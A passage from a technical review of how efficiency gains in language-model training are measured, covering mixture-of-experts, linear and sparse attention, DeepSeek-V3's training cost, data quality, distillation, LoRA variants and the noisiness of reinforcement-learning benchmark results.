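The last row of the table comes from *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), which found that very small mixture-of-experts models perform worse than dense ones at a Chinchilla ratio of 1×. At 20 million active parameters, they outperformed dense models once the training data grew fivefold. Tian and colleagues likewise found that the gain grows with compute. Someone who tried a mixture of experts only in tiny models might therefore have rejected a method that works well in large ones, whereas the usual worry is that small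 tests make a method look better than it is.

All these gains are measured in arithmetic operations, and mixture-of-experts models usually perform fewer operations per chip-hour because tokens have to be sent between chips to reach their experts. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues trained the dense model with 1.8 times the compute. With equal chip-hours, a dense model of the same total size might outperform the mixture-of-experts model even at the best setting Li and colleagues found.

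### What linear attention saves

Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work for a text of N tokens grows with N². Linear attention instead condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size table of numbers, S, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. In the simplest version, the model adds vkᵀ to S for each token and then reads out S·q, where k, v and q are vectors calculated from that token. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state from token to token. The work per token stays constant however long the text is, but a fixed-size table cannot keep every detail.

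Linear attention may save little compute in ordinary training. Epoch AI estimates that in Meta's dense model Llama 3 70B, comparing a token with earlier ones takes as much arithmetic as applying the model's parameters only when there are about 50,000 earlier tokens. In training texts of 8,000 tokens, the average token has 4,000 before it, so the comparisons would add only about 8% to the arithmetic for the parameters. Linear attention mainly saves compute and memory on long documents and when people use the finished model.

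Many developers build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA found in 2024 that pure state-space models fell behind Transformers on tasks that require copying from the prompt, while a hybrid did at least as well as a Transformer. Moonshot reported in 2025 that its hybrid, Kimi Linear, beat full attention under the same training recipe, though Moonshot ran the comparison itself.

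The linear layer that works best on its own does not always make the best hybrid. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), Gated DeltaNet was the most accurate pure linear design at 340 million parameters. The best hybrid instead used HGRN2, with six linear layers for each full-attention layer, and beat the Transformer by 1.2 points. At 1.3 billion parameters, the Gated DeltaNet and HGRN2 hybrids tied.

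### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax used a hybrid of linear and full attention in its model MiniMax-Text-01, then went back to full attention for M2 in October 2025. In a blog post, MiniMax (2025) explained that its small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but larger ones were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where each step depends on the result of the last. The company designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in even larger models.

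Some theory supports the concern. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) analyzes a task that chains functions together and finds that even exponentially many extra linear-attention layers add little to what a few full-attention layers can do.

MiniMax's other reason was software. Linear attention in theory takes less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but many versions spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating, are more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and do not yet work well with common methods for speeding up deployed models.

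The company has not published figures for the deficit in linear attention. The figures in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) come from another kind of hybrid, in which some layers use a sliding window and so can see only recent tokens:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
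| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into English with a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A developer who looked only at the first three rows would have concluded that switching to the hybrid didn't hurt performance. But the comparison put the hybrids at a disadvantage, because MiniMax converted them from a model already trained with full attention. MiniMax notes that attention patterns for retrieving information form early and are hard to change later, so a model trained as a hybrid from the start might have done better.

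In 2026 MiniMax moved away from full attention again, this time to sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind its M3 model. A small index scores all the earlier tokens and picks 16 blocks of 128, and ordinary attention then runs on those 2,048 tokens. Unlike a sliding window, the index can reach any part of the earlier text. In a test with 109 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, the loss was almost identical to full attention's. On one set of long-text tests at 128,000 tokens, a model converted from full attention scored 72.1, against 72.0 for full attention.

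At a million tokens, the method cuts attention's arithmetic by 28.4×, but the measured speedup was 14.2× for processing a prompt and 7.6× for generating an answer. The saving in arithmetic is also limited, because the index still scores every earlier token. If the index vectors have 128 components, which reproduces the 28.4× figure, Lai and colleagues' formula gives a saving of 1.9× at 8,000 tokens and at most 32× at any length.

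### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for China. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and later fine-tuning took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total is $5.576 million. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, and the report's cost table has no entry for the separate reasoning model that DeepSeek used to help fine-tune V3.

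Outsiders could check whether the reported hours were plausible. Epoch AI multiplied the number of active parameters, which can be found from the published model, by the 14.8 trillion training tokens DeepSeek reported, and then by 6. The result was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak rate. That rate is low, so the reported hours look, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million hours using its own formulas. Neither check could confirm the number of tokens or reveal how much DeepSeek had spent on failed experiments.

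*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware by January 2025. This is consistent with the smaller figure because that figure is the rent for one training run, while the larger one is the price of chips that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, also used for research, trading and serving customers.

The run still used little compute for its results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips and performed about as well or worse. The 11-fold difference in hours is close to the difference in active parameters, 405 billion against 37 billion. But DeepSeek also changed the attention layers, the training objective, the data and the numerical precision, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the mixture of experts.

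### Adoption as evidence

Zhao and colleagues describe a standard design that the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral model families share. It includes SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which had both done well in Narang and colleagues' controlled comparison before the first Llama model came out, so their later adoption is consistent with the test results. Mixture-of-experts layers are also widely used, including in DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2. Hybrid attention is less settled, though Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next both use it.

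Narang and colleagues treat the lack of adoption as a sign that most modifications do not transfer. This inference is reasonable for easy changes, since a one-line improvement that worked everywhere would probably spread, but it is weaker for linear attention, which needs new software before it can improve efficiency. Developers can also adopt a change for savings outside training. The standard design includes grouped-query attention, which stores less information about earlier tokens, so the finished model costs less to run.

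Companies also copy each other, so adoption by several of them may not amount to several independent tests. A published comparison from an adopter is more informative. Before MiniMax followed DeepSeek in using many small experts for M2, it trained two models with equal active and total parameters on 500 billion tokens each. Moving from 32 experts to 128 smaller ones raised the MATH score from 19.6 to 24.1 and the coding score from 29.7 to 32.5, while MMLU barely changed. MiniMax had also tested its linear-attention hybrid before adopting it, but on benchmarks that did not reveal the hybrid's weakness.

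## Better training data, synthetic data and distillation

Tests of optimizers and architectures usually keep the training text fixed and compare final losses. Final losses aren't comparable when the training text changes, because some text is easier to predict. Researchers who compare datasets therefore rely mainly on benchmark scores. These are noisier than loss, and a dataset can raise them just by resembling the benchmark.

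Developers can improve training data by selecting from text that people have already written. They filter it, for example with a classifier that picks out pages likely to improve a model. They also adjust the mixture of books, code, news and other sources, and score individual examples to drop the least useful (pruning). Developers can also have a model write or rephrase training text (synthetic data), or train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" (distillation). Synthetic data and distillation both depend on another model, and claimed savings often leave out the compute used for that model.

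### The GPT-2 reproductions

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Andrej Karpathy has since trained models of the same sizes on FineWeb, a newer and much larger collection of filtered web text, and on its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. They matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible of four endings for a short passage. Gundlach compares the number of tokens each model processed:

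| Model | OpenAI | Karpathy | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | About 100 billion | Under 30 billion | 3× to 4× |
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | About 100 billion | About 10 billion | About 10× |

The small model did not even need the educational subset. Willison (2024) describes a 90-minute, $20 run on 10 billion tokens of ordinary FineWeb.

These ratios may not accurately measure the gain from better text, because OpenAI never published how many tokens it used. The 100 billion figure is Karpathy's, and it implies about ten passes over roughly 10 billion tokens. Gundlach quotes other estimates of 12, 20 or 100 passes. With 20 passes, the small model's ratio would be about 20× instead of 10×.

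The repeated passes also inflate the ratio. A model learns less from a page on later passes, and reproductions on FineWeb generally train on each page once. OpenAI could have reached the same result with fewer training tokens by collecting more text of the same quality.

The original runs were also long. At the Chinchilla paper's 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-2 Small needed about 2.5 billion tokens, so 100 billion is a Chinchilla ratio of 40×. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) also describes OpenAI's models as overtrained by this standard, though the Chinchilla paper came out three years after GPT-2. Loss falls very slowly that late in training, so matching even a small improvement takes many more tokens. On the curve that Wen and colleagues fitted for AdamW, a dataset that lowers the loss by 0.05 gives a token speedup of 1.55× in a run of 10 billion tokens and 2.4×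 in a run of 100 billion.

Matching GPT-2 on HellaSwag doesn't show that the new training text is better. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) trained the small model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's own dataset. That model also equalled GPT-2 on HellaSwag, but not on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) or in predicting Wikipedia text. In *gpt2-124m-ckpt*, zzkai098 trained a model with four passes over 10 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, another filtered web dataset. It scored 40.8 on a set of school science questions, against GPT-2's 39.2, and 32.9 on HellaSwag, against 34.3. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text was worse, at 34.4 against GPT-2's 25.4. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the gap in loss is about 0.30, several times larger than most of the gaps between optimizers.

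Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the same amount of data, would account for a 2× to 4× gain. This seems reasonable, but nobody has run the test, which would be to train GPT-2 for one pass through a larger sample of its original kind of data.

Karpathy, as quoted by Willison, can now beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, against about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in cost. It is uncertain how much of that fall came from better data. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software optimization and 8× from better data, but only as a plausible breakdown. If the guess for algorithms were 10× and the hardware and software figures stayed the same, data's share would be 4×.

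### Comparing datasets directly

A cleaner test trains the same model on different datasets. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, used seven datasets, one for each year from 2019 to 2025. It trained each of seven published model recipes from the same years, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, on every dataset. All the models used the same tokenizer and batch size, and the researchers chose the best model size for each combination. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

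At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7×. This comparison avoids repeating training data, which was the worst problem with the GPT-2 reproductions. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 dataset has about 9 billion.

However, the two gains overlap. Changing both recipe and data gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, rather than the 44× that multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give. Data's share therefore depends on which change comes first. Starting from the 2019 recipe, better data gives 12× and the new recipe then adds only about 1.25×. If the recipe changes first, it gives 3.7× and better data then adds about 4×. Data contributes more in either order, but its factor is nearly ten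 times the recipe's when data changes first and only slightly larger when the recipe does.

Imperfect tuning probably also makes the estimated gain from recipes too low. The researchers tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and data and predicted it elsewhere. They warn that their error bars leave out the effect of tuning errors. Their models were also too small to benefit from changes that mainly keep large runs stable.

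Small models seem to be a fairly good guide to which datasets will work best for moderately larger ones. In the 2025 study *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained models on 25 datasets. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. That is useful for choosing between datasets, but 1 billion parameters is far below the size of a commercial model.

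There are reasons to expect some dataset rankings to reverse in larger training runs. In the Patel experiment, the Pile, a varied collection of 22 sources, did much worse than the 2019 dataset, but the researchers expect it to do better eventually because it is much bigger. A 7-billion-parameter model at a Chinchilla ratio of 1× needs 140 billion tokens, or more than 15 passes over the 2019 dataset. The need to repeat text also limits strict filtering. The researchers say that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount, so a company that kept only the best text would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

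The size of the gain also changes during training. In Gundlach's reading of the FineWeb results, better data saves a large share of the tokens early on, then a roughly constant number, and later a growing number again. A single multiple such as "10× fewer tokens" therefore applies only to one stopping point.

### A pruning result that partly replicated

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proposed two scores for deciding which training examples to keep. EL2N measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer, and GraNd measures the length of the gradient an example produces. Both scores are averaged over several models. Images with low scores tend to be typical views of an object, while high-scoring images are often blurry or taken from odd angles.

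Surprisingly, GraNd reportedly worked before any training. Training on a subset of the data picked using scores from randomly initialized networks supposedly gave significantly better results than training on a random subset, and sometimes nearly as good as training on the full dataset.

Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, retested the data-pruning scores EL2N and GraNd on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using an updated version of the original code and a new implementation. EL2N worked as reported, and so did GraNd when computed after some training. But GraNd computed from untrained networks did no better than random pruning, and in the new implementation it did worse.

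The gradient of a one-layer classifier suggests why. For input x, predicted probabilities p and correct answer y, its length is ‖p − y‖ × ‖x‖. In an untrained network, ‖p − y‖ is about the same for every image, so the score mostly reflects ‖x‖, which depends only on the pixel values. Kirsch found a strong correlation between the score and ‖x‖ in real networks.

The original result came from a software bug. When the code tried to load checkpoint 0, the untrained network, the library treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the "untrained" scores came from trained networks. The library's maintainers had fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues did not know about it and had not repeated their experiments with the newer version. They could still reproduce their original numbers with an old copy of the software, so only a retest exposed the error.

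Kirsch computed EL2N, the score that replicated, after 20 of 200 passes over the data, so each scoring model takes a tenth of the compute of a full run. Training five scoring models therefore takes half the compute of a full run, which is as much as discarding half the data saves. The method then reduces total compute only if other runs reuse the smaller dataset.

### DistilBERT and the missing teacher

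In distillation, a student model learns from the full set of probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible tokens, whereas ordinary training uses only the correct token. For the phrase "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful [blank]", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and smaller ones to words such as "story", so the student learns about many plausible answers.

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), Sanh, Debut and colleagues used this method to make a version of BERT with 40% fewer parameters. It scored 77.0 on a set of language tasks, or 97% of BERT's 79.5. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT needed only 3% of the compute that went into BERT, which would be a more than thirtyfold reduction.

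The 3% figure is almost certainly wrong. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 GPUs for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours, but they don't report BERT's training compute. They mention RoBERTa, a later model that was trained on 1,024 GPUs for a day, or 24,576 GPU-hours. DistilBERT's 720 GPU-hours are 2.9% of that, so the figure may have come from comparing DistilBERT with RoBERTa instead of BERT.

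An independent measurement gives a very different result. Wang, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, trained BERT from scratch and then distilled it on the same machine. Pretraining took 368 kilowatt-hours and distillation took 188, or 51% as much. With energy as a rough stand-in for compute, the claimed saving changes as follows:

| What the comparison counts | Cost relative to BERT | Apparent result |
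| --- | --- | --- |
| The quoted figure | 3% | 33× cheaper |
| Distillation only | 51% | 2× cheaper |
| Distillation and a tenth of the teacher | 61% | 1.6× cheaper |
| Distillation and the whole teacher | 151% | 1.5× more expensive |

The right row depends on the question. A company that already has the teacher, or can download it, needs compute only for distillation. The third row would suit a developer who makes ten students from one teacher. But an estimate of the compute needed to reach this level of performance for the first time should include all of the teacher's training. DistilBERT depended heavily on its teacher. It has half as many layers as BERT, and each one started as a copy of a BERT layer. Starting from random values instead lowered its score by 3.7 points, more than the 2.5-point gap between DistilBERT and BERT.

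Even the 2× figure overstates the gain, because DistilBERT performs slightly worse than BERT. Measuring the compute-equivalent gain would mean comparing DistilBERT with a BERT trained just long enough to score 77.0. Distillation now takes less compute, however. *How to Distill your BERT* (2023) reports a better student after 58 hours on a newer GPU, equivalent to about 116 hours on the GPUs that Sanh and colleagues used.

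Distillation is usually meant to produce a model that takes fewer resources to run. Wang and colleagues found that DistilBERT took about half as much energy to fine-tune as BERT. Based on their measurements, the energy saved would offset the energy used for distillation after about 410 fine-tuning runs on their largest task, although they report 86.

The gain also depends on the teacher and on how long the student trains. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that ordinary training works better than distillation if the teacher is too small or poorly trained, or, with a fixed teacher, once the student has enough training compute. Distillation therefore can't replace ever-larger training runs. As Epoch AI points out, it reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't let a developer reach a higher one.

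### The cost of writing synthetic data

Synthetic text raises the same accounting problem, and generating it also takes compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on one takes about 6. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters. Generating them would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training a student with 32 billion parameters on them would take about 8 × 10^20. Leaving out generation would understate the total compute by a little over a quarter. If the developer kept only one answer in four, generation would take more compute than training.

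Both amounts are tiny compared with the compute used to train the teacher, which Epoch AI estimates at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as the student's extra training. The student also started as a finished model, which had taken its own compute to pretrain.

The student's gains vary by subject. A student with 7 billion parameters reached 95% of R1's score on the MATH benchmark (92.8 against 97.3) but only 69% of its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (49.1 against 71.5). Epoch AI estimates savings in pretraining compute of several orders of magnitude on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. Across a broad range of tests, Epoch AI weakly favours an estimate of several-fold, which is more useful for judging general-purpose models.

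Developers also spend compute on choosing and testing data. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) argues that open projects spend too little of their budgets on this work. A project that followed the title's advice could cut its training compute fivefold without lowering its total compute, though other projects could then reuse the data without spending that compute again.

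### Is most progress data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that mostly came from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to a bigger dataset that targets the skills benchmarks measure. Spending on data also supports the argument, since the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence, and a bigger dataset also means more training compute, so the Qwen3 example doesn't separate the effects of data and compute. Millidge also proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data. The Patel experiment later did much the same and found that data produced the larger gain.

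Some evidence suggests a smaller role for data. According to *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, a comment on Byrnes's post, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on algorithms account for all but about 3× of the estimated gain over 11 years. The comment cautions against treating that 3× as the upper limit on data's contribution, because the experiments measured loss, and better data may mainly improve performance on tasks. Epoch AI adds that some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

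Another reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, cites Gopher, a Google DeepMind model family from 2021, as evidence of large algorithmic gains. Gopher reached the same HellaSwag scores as two families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute and without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answers that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. Neither side can separate the two explanations, because nobody outside the company can train a model with Pythia's recipe on Gopher's data. But Gopher was the older model, so general progress in published algorithms can't explain its lead.

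Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Gundlach doubts that data explains most progress in general, but finds the idea more convincing for specialized benchmarks such as FrontierMath, where developers can write training material for the task. The Patel experiment, in contrast, can understate the value of better architectures and optimizers. Its researchers argue that these mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, and a comparison at 10^19 FLOP does not measure that benefit.

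## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers who cannot afford to pretrain a large language model can still adapt an existing one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Papers on both methods report large savings in memory, training examples or labelled answers. They usually measure results with benchmark scores, and some popular benchmarks have only 30 questions, so chance affects these scores far more than it affects validation loss.

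### How LoRA saves memory and compute

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. AdamW's running averages also take up memory, so training needs much more of it than using the model does. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

If W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank is r, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

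If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million parameters. With rank 16, A and B together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many. AdamW then needs running averages only for the parameters in A and B.

LoRA cuts the arithmetic much less. Full fine-tuning takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, and about 2 of these calculate how the parameter should change. LoRA skips nearly all of those 2 because W stays fixed. It therefore saves about a third of the compute, a gain of 1.5×, if it learns as much from each example as full fine-tuning does.

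### Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues reported that LoRA often fell behind full fine-tuning on demanding programming and mathematics tasks, though it preserved more of what the model already knew.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested when LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning. The company fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every condition. On small and medium datasets, high-rank LoRA followed almost the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA fell behind once the dataset was too big for its capacity. LoRA also did worse with large batches in some settings, and raising the rank did not help.

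Two common choices can make LoRA look worse than it is. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts LoRA at a disadvantage. Many papers also followed the original advice to apply LoRA only to the attention layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only LoRA with 250 million parameters did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward layers with 240 million.

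For reinforcement learning, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explains this by how little information the rewards supply. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, so 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

These experiments used a constant learning rate, and the optimizer comparisons showed that rankings can change when the rate decays. Still, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found the same result and the same tenfold difference in learning rates on another model, Qwen3-4B, with a supervised dataset of 6,400 examples. That retest covers only small datasets, where LoRA should do well. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's,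 in line with the calculation above.

### Improved versions of LoRA

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA. PiSSA, which starts A and B from the strongest directions in W, reported about 10% better accuracy on school mathematics problems. DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, reported a 37% gain on commonsense questions.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 had used a single fixed learning rate. They then compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA, tuning the learning rate for each. These are some of their scores for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, averaged over three runs:

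| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | DoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.00011 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 15.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 17.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 | 19.9 |

PiSSA looks 50% better than LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002 but much worse at 0.0011. When each method uses its best learning rate, they differ by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

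PiSSA needs a lower learning rate than LoRA because it initializes its parameters differently. The best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA had about ten times LoRA's curvature at initialization, and that its best learning rate was about ten times lower.

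*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found the same pattern. At a very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA beat LoRA by 64.1 to 52.8 on the mathematics test GSM8K. But when each method used its best learning rate, ordinary LoRA scored higher than most of the variants.

Small real gains remain possible. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the best scores differed by up to 1.8 points on Llama-2-13B, their largest model, on which they tried only four variants. They also note that the developers of another variant, LoRA-One, did sweep the learning rate and still reported a gain of about 2%.

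### How reinforcement learning uses checkable answers

Most of the disputed claims about reinforcement learning involve mathematics problems with known answers. A common algorithm, GRPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
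4. It raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive values and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one round, typically to about 20%.

### Chance on a 30-question test

Many papers report results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. Each problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 points. Two runs of the same model would then differ by 12 points or more about a third of the time.

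A model's score varies less between runs than it would if the model had the same chance of solving every question, because it solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 4.8 points for a model that averaged 28.7. A researcher who ran that model ten times and reported the best score would overstate its average by about 7 points.

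Averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation to 1.5 points, but it doesn't reduce the error from using only 30 questions. By the same figures, a different 30 questions of the same kind would typically change the model's long-run average by about 7 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes part of this error.

Settings add more variation. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Leaving out the expected prompt format lowered scores. The same model's average scores on five computer clusters also differed by up to 8 points, although chance alone would give a spread of 4 or 5 points.

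### Which reinforcement learning gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on each AIME test and three on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They did not repeat the training, so their results show whether a particular finished model is better but not how reliably its training method works.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
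| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting point) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

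The first starting point is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% over it, which disappeared on retesting. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. That may be a little strict, because STILL-3's gain of 6 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times its standard error after allowing for the averaging over ten runs. On AIME 2025, however, STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points.

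Reinforcement learning gave much larger gains on models that had only been pretrained. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500, far more than chance would explain. But it gained 7 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the older test. The newer test is also harder for this model, so a small improvement would be harder to detect.

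### A thousand examples

*LIMO* and *s1*, both from early 2025, reported that about a thousand carefully chosen worked solutions could teach a model to reason well. *LIMO* argues that this works because the model already has the necessary knowledge from pretraining and mainly needs examples of how to use it.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested s1.1, a later version of the *s1* model, and models fine-tuned on more data. All of them started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1.

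| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None added | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| s1.1 | About 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| Bespoke Stratos | About 17,000 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenThinker | About 114,000 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

A thousand examples clearly helped, but they gave only about a third of OpenThinker's gain on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. On AIME 2025, they gave nearly three-quarters. The improvement there is hard to attribute to memorized questions, because the test was written after Qwen2.5 came out.

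As with other distilled models, the figure of a thousand examples excludes the compute used for the teacher and for the student's pretraining. The starting model could already solve 77% of MATH-500, and a model with less mathematics in its pretraining might gain much less. Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison cannot test this possibility because every fine-tuned model in it is a Qwen model.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) made an even more extreme claim, reporting large gains from training on a single problem. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the method on ten models in *Spurious Rewards*. It worked consistently on Qwen models, but with few exceptions it did not improve Llama and OLMo models.

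### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues then replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, for 300 steps:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
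| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

On OLMo2-7B, only correct rewards gave a significant gain. Random and wrong rewards also either helped Llama models little or made them worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, the substitute rewards changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, while correct rewards did clearly better.

A paper that tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500 could therefore report a 20-point gain for a method that teaches the model nothing. Random rewards are a useful control for such papers, as a well-tuned AdamW is for a new optimizer.

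### Why the scores rose

A low starting score explains part of these gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model, against 49.4% in Shao and colleagues' set-up. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from correct rewards shrinks to about 14 points and the gain from random ones to about 6, so random rewards give less than half the benefit of correct ones instead of nearly three-quarters. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, found that an irrelevant prompt improved the score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

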